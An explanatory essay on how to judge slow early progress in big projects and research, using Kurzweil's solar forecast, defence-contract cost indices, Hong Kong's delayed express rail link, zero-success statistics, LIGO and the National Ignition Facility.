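In 2008, Kurzweil was on a panel of engineers that examined how to make solar energy cheaper. Live Science's *Solar Power to Rule in 20 Years, Futurists Say* quotes the forecast that followed, which was that solar use was doubling every two years and would therefore grow 1,000-fold in 20 years, meeting all the world's energy needs. Later versions started from half a per cent, eight doublings from 100 per cent, which Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil* says would take 16 years. In an interview quoted in Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil uses math to prove that we have no energy crisis*, Kurzweil added a couple of doublings to allow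 for growing demand and arrived at 20 years.

Solar Power World (2016) reported a talk in which Kurzweil checked the forecast against new data. He said that solar had supplied 0.5 per cent of the world's energy in 2012, and that people had dismissed it as they had the genome project. Four years later, he said, it supplied 2 per cent, "right on schedule", and was six doublings, or 12 years, from 100 per cent. Morris (2016), in *Ray Kurzweil*, pointed out that six doublings of 2 per cent make 128 per cent. The forecast was for 2028, and most of the 12 years have now passed.

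Kurzweil's starting figures were wrong. Pew Research Center's *How global energy production is changing in 6 charts* (2026), using data from the energy think tank Ember, puts solar at 0.43 per cent of the world's electricity in 2012 and 1.33 per cent in 2016. The first figure is close to Kurzweil's 0.5, so he may have mistaken solar's share of electricity for its share of all energy, which also includes the fuel burned in cars, furnaces and boilers. His figure for 2016 was too high even for electricity, since solar did not reach 2 per cent until 2018.

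Solar's share of all energy was far smaller. In 2016, solar panels generated 327 terawatt-hours, or 1.2 exajoules, about 0.2 per cent of world energy supply. Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) reports 2,778 terawatt-hours of solar generation for 2025, about 10 exajoules. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts total energy supply that year at just over 600 exajoules. Solar therefore supplied about 1.7 per cent of the world's energy in 2025, less than the share Kurzweil claimed for it in 2016.

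That percentage understates how useful solar power is. Evans and Nam (2026), in *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*, explain that the Energy Institute counts all the energy in coal, oil and gas, about two-thirds of which is lost as heat, but only the electricity a solar panel produces. In an example from Our World in Data, one unit of electricity takes three units of coal or two of gas. Counting solar, wind and hydropower as the fuel they replace, at those ratios, would put solar's share of the world's energy at between 3 and 4.5 per cent in 2025, and still well below 1 per cent in 2016.

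Solar's share of electricity is the measure most favourable to Kurzweil. The table compares the actual share with two versions of his forecast, one starting from his own figure and one from the correct figure. It also includes a linear forecast that Morris attributed to "many analysts", in which solar would add half a percentage point a year and reach 12 per cent after 20 years.

| Year | Doubling every two years from 2% | Doubling every two years from 1.33% | Adding 0.5 points a year to 2% | Actual share of electricity |
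|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2% | 1.3% | 2% | 1.3% |
| 2018 | 4% | 2.7% | 3% | 2.2% |
| 2020 | 8% | 5.3% | 4% | 3.2% |
| 2022 | 16% | 10.6% | 5% | 4.6% |
| 2024 | 32% | 21% | 6% | 6.9% |
| 2025 | 45% | 30% | 6.5% | 8.8% |

Kurzweil's forecast for 2025 was about five times too high. The wrong starting figure accounts for a factor of 1.5 and the wrong doubling time for a factor of 3.4. The linear forecast was much closer, and until 2022 it was too high.

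### What the argument got right

The linear forecast came close partly because it also began from the inflated 2 per cent. Solar's real share rose by only 0.26 percentage points in 2016. Extending that rise in a straight line would have given 3.7 per cent for 2025, less than half the true figure. Solar added 1.8 points in 2025 alone. Low Carbon Power's *10% of global electricity is generated from Solar in 2025/2026* puts solar at nearly a tenth of the world's electricity in the year to September 2026. If the growth of recent years continues, solar will pass 12 per cent in 2027, nine years earlier than the linear forecast predicted.

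Kurzweil was also right that growth would remain roughly exponential for a long time. Econlib (2008) argued that it would take great luck for solar to double every two years for 20 years. Without an efficient and scalable technology, solar use would at some point stop doubling that fast, and with one, it should start doubling faster. Between 2008 and 2025, solar generation doubled every 2.2 years on average. It grew 234-fold, close to the 362-fold growth implied by the 2008 forecast.

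Yet the same forecast was badly wrong about when solar would meet all the world's energy needs. Multiplying by 1,000 gives 100 per cent only if the starting share is 0.1 per cent, but in 2008 solar supplied slightly less than 0.01 per cent of the world's energy. Starting from that lower share adds more than three doublings, or about seven years at the rate solar achieved.

Kurzweil did better on price. He told Live Science that solar could compete with fossil fuels within five years. Fortune (2020) gave him credit when new solar projects were offering some of the cheapest electricity ever seen, and recalled that hardly anyone had believed him when he made the forecast. He may have been a few years early, but his cost forecast was more useful to an investor than solar's tiny market share in 2008.

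### Where the solar forecast failed

The doubling time was already getting longer when Kurzweil announced that solar was on schedule. Output had doubled every 1.8 years between 2000 and 2012, so his two-year figure described the past fairly well. The next table gives doubling times calculated from Pew Research Center's figures, along with the time solar panel prices took to halve.

| Period | Output doubled every | Share of electricity doubled every | Panel price halved every |
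|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 1.3 years | 1.4 years | 1.9 years |
| 2012–2016 | 2.3 years | 2.5 years | 5.6 years |
| 2016–2025 | 2.9 years | 3.3 years | 6.0 years (to 2024) |

If solar had doubled twice between 2012 and 2016, as Kurzweil said, its share of electricity would have risen from 0.43 to 1.7 per cent. It rose to only 1.33 per cent. The gap of 0.4 percentage points matters because solar still needed 6.2 more doublings to reach 100 per cent. It would get there in 2028 if each doubling took two years, and in late 2036 if each took 3.3 years.

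Panel prices were a clearer warning, because they took about two years to halve between 2008 and 2012 and nearly three times as long after that. By 2016, falling prices were a weaker reason to expect solar power to keep doubling rapidly. Ember reports that solar generation still doubles roughly every three years, much faster than prices halve, so growth must also depend on buyers spending more.

Scientific American's *AI's Power Needs Will Destroy the Renewable Energy Revolution* describes Swanson's law, a rule of thumb that solar panel prices fall by about 20 per cent each time the world's installed capacity doubles. Buying twice as many panels at 80 per cent of the price costs 1.6 times as much, so if annual purchases doubled along with capacity, six doublings would multiply annual spending on panels by about 17. The genome project's leaders could estimate the cost of the remaining work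 and ask a few funders for the money, whereas solar power depends on millions of separate buyers, and on grids and batteries that can supply power after dark.

The Scientific American article's author made a similar argument in 2015, that solar was around the midpoint on its way to almost 100 per cent of the world's power. He or she now fears that AI data centres will consume the gains. Growing demand has not been the main problem so far. World electricity generation rose by 29 per cent between 2016 and 2025, which reduced solar's share by about a third of one doubling, less than Kurzweil had allowed for. Evans and Nam estimate that data centres accounted for 2 per cent of electricity use and 15 per cent of its growth in 2025.

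Kurzweil did consider one possible limit, the supply of sunlight. When Israel's prime minister asked whether there was enough, Kurzweil replied that one part in 10,000 of it would meet all the world's energy needs. But solar can run into other limits long before it runs out of sunlight, and early data are little help in predicting where those limits are.

Even without such limits, solar would have to double its share of electricity every ten months from 2025 to reach 100 per cent in 2028. Its share of all energy, as the Energy Institute counts it, would have to double every six months. The last time solar's share of electricity doubled within two years was between 2010 and 2012.

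## What do the records of large projects say about slow starts?

The genome project and solar power are only two cases, and people remember them because they did well. Defence contracts and public works provide a broader sample. Since 1967, the US Department of Defense has set standards for measuring progress against a written plan, so researchers can compare the early progress of hundreds of contracts with how they ended.

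### Earned value management

*Earned value management* compares the work a team has finished with the work it planned to finish by now and with the money it has spent. It counts each task at its budgeted cost, regardless of its actual cost. Suppose a council plans to build ten kilometres of cycle path in ten months, at a steady pace and a cost of £100,000 per kilometre. After five months, the crew has finished three kilometres and spent £400,000.

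| Measure | Definition | Cycle path after five months |
|---|---|---|
| Planned value | Budgeted cost of the work due by now | £500,000 |
| Earned value | Budgeted cost of the work finished | £300,000 |
| Actual cost | Money spent on that work | £400,000 |
| Schedule index | Earned value ÷ planned value | 0.60 |
| Cost index | Earned value ÷ actual cost | 0.75 |

The completion fraction is the earned value divided by the total budget, or 30 per cent. If the remaining kilometres cost the same on average as the first three, the path will cost £1.33 million, which is the budget divided by the cost index. To stay within £1 million, the crew would have to do £700,000 worth of work with the remaining £600,000, which requires a cost index of 1.17. Its index so far is only 0.75, so the council should doubt any promise to finish within budget.

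A low completion fraction lowers the schedule index only if the plan called for more progress by that point. A team that is 1 per cent complete halfway through its schedule, as planned, has an index of 1. The genome laboratories were well ahead of their plan in 1998, and their index would have been 3.6 if their managers had counted bases instead of money.

The schedule index is unreliable late in a project. When the crew finishes the tenth kilometre, earned value and planned value will both be £1 million, so the index will be 1 even if the path is seven months late. Petter, Ritschel and White (2015), in *Stability Properties in Department of Defense Contracts*, cite research showing that the index stops being useful once a contract is about two-thirds complete. They use a time-based version instead. The crew has done three months of planned work in five months, which gives 0.60. If it finishes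 in month 17, its final score will be 0.59.

### Does early performance settle the final cost?

In January 1991 the US Defense Secretary, Richard Cheney, cancelled the A-12, a stealth bomber for the Navy, and complained that nobody could tell him its final cost. Christensen and Templin (2002), in *EAC Evaluation Methods*, report that a Navy investigator found many estimates, some much more reasonable than others. The investigator thought the programme manager's estimate was too low because, in the department's experience, overruns tend to grow once a contract is 20 per cent complete. When the A-12 was 48 per cent complete, its cost index was 0.76. To meet the budget, the contractors needed an index of 1.22 on the remaining work, which meant becoming 60 per cent more efficient.

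Two years later Christensen and Heise, in *Cost Performance Index Stability*, tested the department's experience against 155 defence contracts from 44 programmes. They called a contract stable if the highest and lowest values of its cost index from a given point to the end were less than 0.20 apart. Measured from 20 per cent completion, 134 contracts (86 per cent) were stable, and measured from 50 per cent, all but two were.

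Christensen and Heise acknowledge that this stability is partly arithmetic, because the index averages all the work done so far. A contractor with an index of 0.8 who wants to finish at 0.9 needs an index of 0.93 on the remaining work if the contract is 20 per cent complete, 1.03 if it is half complete, and 1.8 if it is 80 per cent complete. When Christensen and Heise calculated the index separately for each six-month period, only 32 per cent of contracts were stable even in their second half.

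At 20 per cent completion, however, contractors still had plenty of work left in which to raise the index. Few did, and it drifted downwards in 126 of the 155 contracts. Christensen and Heise therefore recommend treating the cost projected from the current index as a minimum.

Later writers turned these results into a stricter "stability rule", that the final index will be within 0.10 of its value at 20 per cent completion. Christensen and Templin justify this rule by saying that the 1993 range was below 0.20 for every contract, but 21 of the 155 contracts had exceeded 0.20. If a contract's index falls from 0.95 to 0.80, the range is 0.15, so the contract is stable by the 1993 definition and unstable by the newer one. The same fall raises its projected overrun from 5 to 25 per cent of the budget.

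Christensen and Templin tested the stricter rule on 240 contracts and largely confirmed it, but they tested the average change in the index rather than counting how many contracts stayed within the limit. Among the 147 contracts that ended before 1992, the index changed by 0.085 on average, with a standard deviation just as large. That average is below the 0.10 limit, but the index could still have changed much more on many of the contracts. For the 41 contracts under way at the end of 1991, the average change was 0.117, which is above the limit.

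In 2008, Kym Henderson and Ofer Zwikael challenged the rule with data from 45 smaller information technology and construction projects in Britain, Israel and Australia. They found that the index usually settled very late, often after 80 per cent completion. They also argued that the rule failed for defence contracts, based on looking at charts in an unpublished study.

Petter and colleagues then applied the competing definitions to the same 209 defence contracts, which removed differences between samples. At 20 per cent completion, 83 per cent of contracts were stable by the range definition, but only 56 per cent had an index that was within 0.10 of its final value and stayed there. That share did not pass 80 per cent until the contracts were 55 per cent complete, or 75 per cent complete for the time-based schedule index.

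| Study | Sample | Test from 20% completion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christensen and Heise | 155 US defence contracts | Range under 0.20 | 86% of contracts passed |
| Christensen and Templin | 240 US defence contracts | Average change under 0.10 | 0.067 to 0.117, depending on the period |
| Henderson and Zwikael | 45 smaller projects in three countries | Final index within 0.10 | Usually stable only very late |
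| Petter and colleagues | 209 US defence contracts | Range under 0.20 | 83% of contracts passed |
| Petter and colleagues | The same 209 contracts | Final index within 0.10 | 56% of contracts passed |

Most of the disagreement about defence contracts therefore comes from the definition. An overrun at 20 per cent completion is good evidence that the contract will end over budget, but poor evidence of how far over. Even the 56 per cent may be too favourable, because Petter and colleagues started with 822 contracts and left out the 165 whose managers had replaced the original budget with a larger one. They note that nobody can predict which contracts will need a new budget.

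Petter and colleagues also found that the cost index varied more on development contracts than on production contracts, where the contractor is making more of something that already exists. In Christensen and Heise's sample, the index stabilised on average at 9 per cent completion for production contracts with a fixed scope, and at 20 per cent for development contracts to which the customer had added a lot of new work.

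None of these results covers a project that is still near zero. Christensen and Templin start at 20 per cent complete because earlier figures are often missing or unreliable. One reason is that a contractor can take more than a year to set up its baseline plan. A project on the Rayleigh curve reaches 20 per cent about a quarter of the way through its schedule, but a 15-year project whose progress doubles every year takes 12.7 years to reach it, so these studies offer no guidance for most of that project's life.

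### A slow start that did signal trouble

In January 2010 work began on a 26-kilometre underground railway linking Hong Kong to mainland China's high-speed network. The government paid for the line and gave the work to the city's railway company, MTR Corporation. *Written Statement of Mr. Lau Ka-keung* gives the approved budget as HK$66.8 billion and the date for the line to be ready as August 2015. Lau was the director of highways, and his department supervised MTR.

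A committee of the city's legislature later investigated the delays. Three chapters of its report, *Early Construction Stage*, *Difficult Stage* and *Very Difficult Stage*, contain the progress figures that MTR gave the government. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these figures. The final column divides the planned 66 months by the ratio of actual to planned progress.

| Date | Planned | Actual | Actual ÷ planned | Opening date if the ratio held |
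|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of December 2012 | 46.1% | 31.4% | 0.68 | March 2018 |
| Reported March 2013 | 51.9% | 34.3% | 0.66 | June 2018 |
| Reported April 2013 | 53.9% | 37.6% | 0.70 | December 2017 |
| End of May 2013 | 61.8% | 39.7% | 0.64 | September 2018 |
| End of December 2013 | 81.4% | 51.3% | 0.63 | October 2018 |
| Reported April 2014 | 85.5% | 54.8% | 0.64 | September 2018 |

The line opened on 23 September 2018, according to the Highways Department's *Hong Kong Section of Guangzhou*. The match is partly luck, since MTR later drew up a new schedule, but even the first row is off by only six months, and MTR was still promising a 2015 opening at the time.

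The plan allowed for a slow start, with only 46 per cent of the work due by the end of 2012, when 53 per cent of the time had passed. Progress then sped up from about 11 percentage points a year to 20 in 2013, so MTR could truthfully have said that work was accelerating. But 35 points were planned for 2013, so the gap between planned and actual progress doubled from 15 points to 30.

Leading indicators were also poor. All eight tunnel contracts ran into unexpected ground conditions, and on six the contractors never reached the planned rate of production. The Independent Expert Panel's *Report of the Hong Kong Section of the Guangzhou-Shenzhen-Hong Kong Express Rail* (2014) says that MTR's consultants warned before construction that the schedule was achievable but "extremely tight", and that the terminus would need unusually high rates of output. MTR itself considered its reserve for unforeseen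 costs, 4.4 per cent of the construction cost, to be inadequate.

MTR relied on what it called delay recovery measures, mostly changes in construction methods. It adopted more than 50 on the four main terminus contracts. Some helped, such as buying a second boring machine for one tunnel, but the panel found no sign that MTR had a process for measuring the benefits of these measures. The government's monitoring consultant reported in March 2012 that they had not begun to have "any meaningful impact". MTR also had no single schedule for the whole project, so it could spend effort speeding up contracts that were not delaying the opening.

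The company's reputation made its assurances easier to believe. Since 1998 MTR and the railway company it merged with had delivered ten major lines within their original budgets and with only small delays. Judged by those projects, a recovery was plausible. But MTR had never built a high-speed line or one that crossed the border, and experts hired by its board later described high-speed railways as notoriously difficult to build on time. Hong Kong's line was also the first high-speed railway in the world to run entirely underground.

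Few outsiders could make the calculation in the table, because the government repeated the 2015 target in its first five half-yearly reports to legislators without giving planned and actual percentages. In March 2013 MTR's projects director told its board that all projects were on target. A month later, the contractor for the northern part of the terminus proposed June 2016 as its completion date. The director rejected that date and asked for ways to open part of the line in 2015.

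In November 2013 officials wanted to tell legislators that the line might not open in 2015. MTR's chief executive objected that the company would lose its leverage over contractors if it admitted this, and officials agreed to keep the target for the time being. A deadline that managers use to put pressure on contractors is a poor forecast, and people outside the project may not know whether they are hearing a forecast or a deadline of this kind. MTR finally announced the delay in April 2014, two weeks after a rainstorm flooded a tunnel and a boring machine. The storm made the delay worse, but the project had been about a third behind its plan for more than a year.

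The expert panel partly blamed a company culture that discouraged people from reporting bad news unless they also had a solution. Yau reports in *MTR Corp to blame for covering up delays to high-speed rail link* that the legislators' committee found a "deliberate cover-up", and that five members wrote a minority report demanding that the transport secretary and the director of highways also be held responsible.

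The first new plan put completion in 2017 and the cost at about HK$71.5 billion, the South China Morning Post reported. A later plan set the opening for the third quarter of 2018. In March, probably of 2017, the project was 90 per cent complete against that plan's target of 85.9 per cent, according to another South China Morning Post report. The schedule index had risen from 0.64 to 1.05, mainly because the target had changed. Under the original plan, the railway should by then have been carrying passengers for more than a year and a half. The line opened on time under the later plan.

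The final cost depends on what it includes. Hong Kong Free Press (2018) gives HK$86.4 billion. The Hong Kong Government's *Capital Works Reserve Fund* lists HK$85.1 billion of construction spending up to March 2025, 27 per cent above the budget legislators approved. MTR Corporation's *Independent Auditor's Report* for 2025 uses HK$84.42 billion, 30 per cent above the HK$65 billion in MTR's agreement with the government. The line opened three years late and took 57 per cent longer than planned.

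### Slow planning and slow delivery

Hong Kong's planners had moved quickly before construction began. The government reached its agreement with MTR 22 months after deciding to support the line, compared with an average of 45 months for four other Hong Kong railways and an international benchmark of 37. The legislators concluded that this haste had left local objections unresolved. Villagers and other protesters resisted giving up land on the route, which delayed the start of two tunnel contracts by 225 and 130 days.

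In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), written with the journalist Dan Gardner, Bent Flyvbjerg, the critic of the Hiding Hand, advises project leaders to "think slow, act fast", meaning that they should plan slowly and deliver quickly. Planners can test and discard ideas cheaply while the project is still only drawings and models. Once construction starts, a mistake can leave crews and machines idle, and the longer the work takes, the more likely it is that something else will go wrong.

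Of the more than 16,000 projects in the database Flyvbjerg and Gardner draw on, only 8.5 per cent met both their budgets and their deadlines, and 0.5 per cent also delivered the promised benefits. In an earlier paper, *What Causes Cost Overrun in Transport Infrastructure Projects?* (2004), Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl found that each additional year between the decision to build and the start of operations was associated with an average increase of 4.64 percentage points in cost overrun.

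Delay may not cause all of the extra cost, because difficult ground can make a tunnel both slow and expensive. The evidence for slow planning is also weaker than the evidence against slow delivery. The success rates do not measure how long each team spent planning, and Flyvbjerg and Gardner rest much of their case on individual histories. Hong Kong fits their advice only in part. The legislators found no evidence that the short planning period had affected the site investigation, although MTR had told them that the land dispute limited the investigation for one of the tunnels.

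A project with nothing to show halfway through its schedule may be on time if it is still in a planned design phase. If the team is already building at two-thirds of the planned rate, as in Hong Kong, more time will not fix the problem unless something raises the rate.

### How far this applies to research

Earned value works only if managers can list the tasks and price them before work begins. A railway engineer knows that the last kilometre of tunnel will bring the line closer to opening. But a researcher can complete every planned experiment on time and within budget, and learn that the idea was wrong. The earned value would be 100 per cent even though the researcher might have solved none of the problem.

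Some research projects include a lot of ordinary construction, and the records are relevant to that part. Physicists building a gravitational-wave detector can earn value for each mirror they install, years before they detect anything. If they keep missing their planned installation rates, the records of tunnel projects are a reasonable guide to when the detector will be ready, but not to whether it will find a signal.

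The defence studies also cannot be used to calculate the likelihood ratio for a slow start, because they leave out projects that stopped early. Petter and colleagues included only contracts that were at least 85 per cent complete by 2012, and Christensen and Templin needed data from beyond 80 per cent completion. A project cancelled around its midpoint, like the A-12, could not be included. The samples can show how much a slow or expensive contract will overrun if it continues to the end, but not how often such contracts are abandoned. Research funders often need to know the chance of abandonment most of all, because a research project may never reach its goal, however much is spent.

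## What does a long run with no result at all tell?

A railway that is a third built shows how fast its builders work, but people searching for a cure, a proof or a signal from space may work for years without a single success. Statisticians have simple rules for interpreting zero successes, but the rules assume that each attempt is much like the last, which is rarely true in research.

### Counting failures

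Suppose every attempt has the same chance p of success, whatever happened in earlier attempts. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. This equals 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n failures, statisticians can say with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is below about 3/n, which they call the *rule of three*.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons remember the rule when colleagues report that a complication has never happened, provided the sample is larger than 30. After 300 operations without a complication, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. Similarly, an AI model that fails all 50 problems on a test might still solve up to 6 per cent of problems like them.

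The 3/n figure is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the true rate may be zero. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that decision makers who use the rule to compare treatments can reach incoherent assessments. Similarly, in research, if one approach has failed in all 30 attempts and another in all 300, their limits are 10 per cent and 1 per cent, so anyone who treats the limits as estimates will favour the approach people have tried less.

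Estimating the success rate from a run of failures requires an assumption about how likely each rate was beforehand. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After n failures and no successes, a rate of p has a weight proportional to (1 − p)^n, and the average rate under those weights is 1/(n + 2). By Laplace's rule, after 100 failures the next attempt has a just under 1 per cent chance of success.

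Laplace's assumption is too generous for most research. It gives the first attempt at anything a 50 per cent chance of success and assigns zero probability to the task being impossible, even if the task is to build a perpetual-motion machine. After 100 failures, it still implies about a 50 per cent chance of at least one success in the next 100 attempts, and after 1,000 failures it implies about the same chance for the next 1,000.

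Other assumptions meant to express ignorance give different answers. After 100 failures, a popular one called Jeffreys' prior puts the chance of success on the next try at about 0.5 per cent, half of Laplace's figure. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that, because these assumptions disagree, people should use whatever they know about the problem, and that "it is better to be candid than conservative".

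The rules can also mislead when attempts share a flaw or differ in their chance of success. If 100 experiments all used the same contaminated chemical, their failures are little more evidence than a single failure. A team's chance of success is better than its record suggests if it learns from its mistakes, and worse if it tried its best ideas first. Wu's *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* models researchers who cannot tell whether they failed because the idea was bad or because the problem is hard. In the model, they do best by alternating between new approaches and ones they had set aside.

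### Problems of unknown difficulty

Many research problems have no comparable attempts to count, and nobody knows their difficulty even to within a factor of ten. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, published by the Global Priorities Project, proposes a way to reason about them. It treats each problem as all-or-nothing, with an unknown difficulty D, the total effort needed to solve it.

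Someone who cannot say whether a problem needs one person-year or a thousand has little reason to think that D, the effort needed, is more likely to lie between 1 and 2 than between 2 and 4, or between 500 and 1,000. Cotton-Barratt therefore assumes beforehand that each doubling of total effort is equally likely to bring success, although each takes twice as much work as the one before. If D lies between x and y, the chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is log(z/x)/log(y/x).

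The problem may also be impossible. Suppose a team has spent one person-year on a problem and believes it has a 50 per cent chance of solving it within ten more doublings of effort, or 1,024 person-years in total. If that chance is spread evenly, each doubling has a 5 per cent chance of producing the solution. The other 50 per cent is the chance that the problem is impossible or would take much more work.

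Five fruitless doublings rule out 25 of the 50 percentage points assigned to success. That leaves 25 points for success and 50 for failure, so the chance of success within the ten doublings has fallen to 25/75, or 33 per cent. But the chance of success in the next doubling has risen from 5 per cent to 5/75, or 6.7 per cent. The last column of the table divides the cost of the next doubling by its chance of success.

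| Fruitless doublings | Person-years spent | Chance of success within the ten doublings | Chance that the next doubling succeeds | Value of a solution that would justify the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 5.0% | 20 person-years |
| 3 | 8 | 41% | 5.9% | 136 person-years |
| 5 | 32 | 33% | 6.7% | 480 person-years |
| 7 | 128 | 23% | 7.7% | 1,664 person-years |
| 9 | 512 | 9% | 9.1% | 5,632 person-years |

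After a run of fruitless doublings, the next doubling is more likely to succeed than any before it, even though the project as a whole is less likely to succeed than ever. The likelihood ratio for five fruitless doublings is 0.5, because half of the problems that are solvable within ten doublings, and all of the others, would have produced nothing by then. Whether to continue depends mostly on how much work it would take. If a solution is worth 1,000 person-years, the team should give up after seven fruitless doublings.

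In this model, the amount of effort matters, not the number of years. Ten people working for ten years put in 100 person-years, which 100 people could match in one year. A decade without a result is therefore weak evidence against a problem that hardly anyone has worked on. But for a team of fixed size, each doubling of total effort takes as long as all the previous work combined.

Cotton-Barratt compares his model with another, the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of success from one more unit of effort is α/z, where z is the effort so far and α measures how tractable such problems are. Laplace's rule is almost the same as setting α to 1, while a 6.7 per cent chance per doubling corresponds to an α of about 0.1. In all these models, each extra unit of effort is less likely to bring success as failures accumulate, but the chance itself differs widely between them.

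He suggests estimating α from a broad range of solved problems. Leaving out abandoned problems would make new ones look too easy.

Spreading the chance of success evenly over doublings is also wrong when researchers know something about the difficulty. If a slow method is certain to work at a cost of 100,000, the chance of succeeding at exactly that point is large. If the work includes a routine part that costs 1,000, it cannot succeed before then. Researchers can also often see that a solution is not close. As Cotton-Barratt points out, nobody today expects another $100 to deliver fusion power. Solving some of the sub-questions may not change the chance of success much, because one of the others may contain nearly all the difficulty.

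### A silence that astronomers expected

The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) is a pair of American detectors that look for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space created when objects such as black holes spiral together and merge. According to *Compact Binary Coalescences in the Band of Ground-based Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2009), the original version, Initial LIGO, completed two years of observation at its designed sensitivity in autumn 2007. It had detected no gravitational waves when it closed for an upgrade in 2010.

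In *Predictions for the Rates of Compact Binary Coalescences*, Abadie, Abbott and colleagues (2010) estimated how many mergers the detectors should see. They were most confident about pairs of neutron stars, the dense remnants of exploded stars, because radio astronomers had already found several such pairs in our galaxy. Initial LIGO and its European partner Virgo would probably detect 0.02 of these mergers a year, or one every 50 years. The plausible range was 0.0002 to 0.2 a year.

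Adding the likely rates for mergers that involve black holes brings the total to about 0.03 expected detections a year. The chance of detecting nothing over two years was therefore 94 per cent. Although the estimate appeared after those two years of observation, its figure for neutron stars came from radio observations independent of LIGO, so astronomers had not fitted it to the result.

The upgraded version, Advanced LIGO, was to be about ten times more sensitive, so it would detect mergers ten times as far away and search about a thousand times as much space. Abadie and colleagues expected it to detect about 40 neutron-star mergers a year, 2,000 times as many as before. At full sensitivity, it would search as much in nine hours as Initial LIGO had in two years. Anyone who measured effort in years or dollars would have badly underestimated how much the upgrade improved the chances of a detection.

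Astronomers could also work out how long a run without detections should worry them. Even the pessimistic rates for Advanced LIGO added up to one detection a year. If those rates were right, the chance of detecting nothing in three years at full sensitivity would be e^(−3), or 5 per cent. This is another form of the rule of three. Several more years without a detection would have suggested a serious mistake in either the instruments or the astronomy.

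Advanced LIGO detected its first gravitational wave on 14 September 2015, before it had reached full sensitivity. The wave came from two merging black holes, of about 36 and 29 times the mass of the Sun. The first detection of merging neutron stars followed in August 2017. Forecasters had been much less sure about black holes, and thought Advanced LIGO could plausibly detect anywhere from 0.4 to 1,000 black hole mergers a year. They had also assumed black holes of only ten solar masses. Heavier pairs produce stronger waves, so the detectors can pick them up from further away.

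### A laser that missed its deadline by ten years

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a $3.5 billion laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had no such independent forecast. It focuses 192 beams on a small metal cylinder, which converts the light into X-rays that crush a capsule of hydrogen fuel. The aim is *ignition*. *Lessons from fusion ignition and the implications for fusion energy science* (Hurricane, 2023) distinguishes two meanings of the word. The first is the tipping point at which heat from fusion makes the reaction run away. The second, scientific breakeven, is the point at which the fuel releases more energy than the laser delivered.

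When NIF opened in 2009, its supporters all but guaranteed ignition. Government auditors soon had doubts, and Laser Focus World's *New US GAO report criticizes NIF program* quotes them calling ignition by late 2010 "unlikely". A formal campaign ended in September 2012 without achieving ignition. According to the American Nuclear Society, NIF had by then reached about a tenth of the conditions for ignition, and a panel of experts concluded that there were too many uncertainties to predict whether the approach would ever work. A government newsletter, quoted in Moses (2012), was more optimistic, admitting that the programme had missed its goal but saying that researchers were "much, much closer".

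In May 2016 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which funds NIF, published a review of progress since 2012, after consulting 20 experts (*DOE/NNSA Releases Two Important Reports and Status and Plans for Inertial Fusion*, 2016). According to a passage quoted in Physics Today's *NIF may never ignite, DOE admits* (2016), the question was "if the NIF will be able to reach ignition in its current configuration", rather than when. The computer models that had predicted success left out important physics. The review judged ignition unlikely within one or two years and uncertain over the next five (quoted in Physics Today's *NIF quest hobbled from the start*, 2016).

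NIF passed the tipping point in August 2021 and breakeven in December 2022. The table shows its fusion yields in kilojoules (kJ) and megajoules (MJ). The 2018 figure comes from *NIF achieves record double fusion yield* (2018), and most of the later ones come from *Achievement of Target Gain Larger than Unity in an Inertial Fusion Experiment* (Abu-Shawareb, 2024), *Inertial Fusion Energy* (Grace, 2026) and *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026). The 2011 figure is a rough calculation from Abu-Shawareb's statement that the ratio of fusion energy to laser energy rose about a thousandfold in 11 years.

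| Date | Fusion yield | Share of the laser energy |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | About 3 kJ | About 0.15% |
| Late 2013 | 14 kJ | 0.8% |
| 2018 | 54 kJ | 3% |
| November 2020 | 0.1 MJ | 5% |
| February 2021 | 0.17 MJ | 9% |
| August 2021 | 1.3 MJ | 72% |
| September 2022 | 1.2 MJ | 57% |
| December 2022 | 3.15 MJ | 154% |
| July 2023 | 3.88 MJ | 189% |
| October 2023 | 2.4 MJ and 3.4 MJ | Over 100% |
| February 2024 | 5.2 MJ | Over 200% |
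| February 2025 | 5.0 MJ | 240% |
| April 2025 | 8.6 MJ | 413% |

In 2016 the strongest case for the National Ignition Facility (NIF) measured progress by how many of the requirements for ignition it had met, rather than by its energy yield. The yield was only about 1 per cent of the laser energy, but the news site Townhall (2016) reported that scientists claimed to have met a third of the requirements, up from a tenth in 2012. Between late 2013 and 2018 the yield doubled about every 2.3 years. Extrapolating that pace would have put breakeven around 2030, which was too pessimistic.

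Instead, the yield rose about eightfold between February and August 2021. Near the tipping point, a slightly better implosion lets the fuel heat itself, so the yield jumps, and small flaws can reduce it just as sharply. In five similar shots after August 2021, uneven compression and impurities in the fuel cut the yield by factors of about two to five. Someone judging by those five shots alone could have concluded that the August record was a fluke.

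The reviewers' judgement in 2016 was reasonable given the evidence they had. The main grounds for confidence had been computer models, which experiments had shown to be wrong. The reviewers never wrote that ignition was impossible, and their short-term forecast was correct. NIF reached the tipping point five years and three months after the review, just after the period they had called uncertain.

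NIF also needed improvements that nobody could count on in 2016. Grace reports that pits and voids in the capsules fell a hundredfold between 2018 and 2021, and that the capsules' fill tube shrank from 10 to 2 micrometres across. Engineers raised the laser energy from 1.9 to 2.05 MJ before the breakeven shot. But the August 2021 shot used 1.89 MJ, close to the laser's original design, so the reviewers' phrase "in its current configuration" does not fully explain why they were so doubtful.

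They might have given more weight to evidence that the fuel had begun to heat itself. In the 2013 shot, self-heating produced about half of the 14 kJ yield, even though the total was below 1 per cent of the laser energy. This was a leading indicator because ignition depends on self-heating, but it did not show that the remaining obstacles could be overcome.

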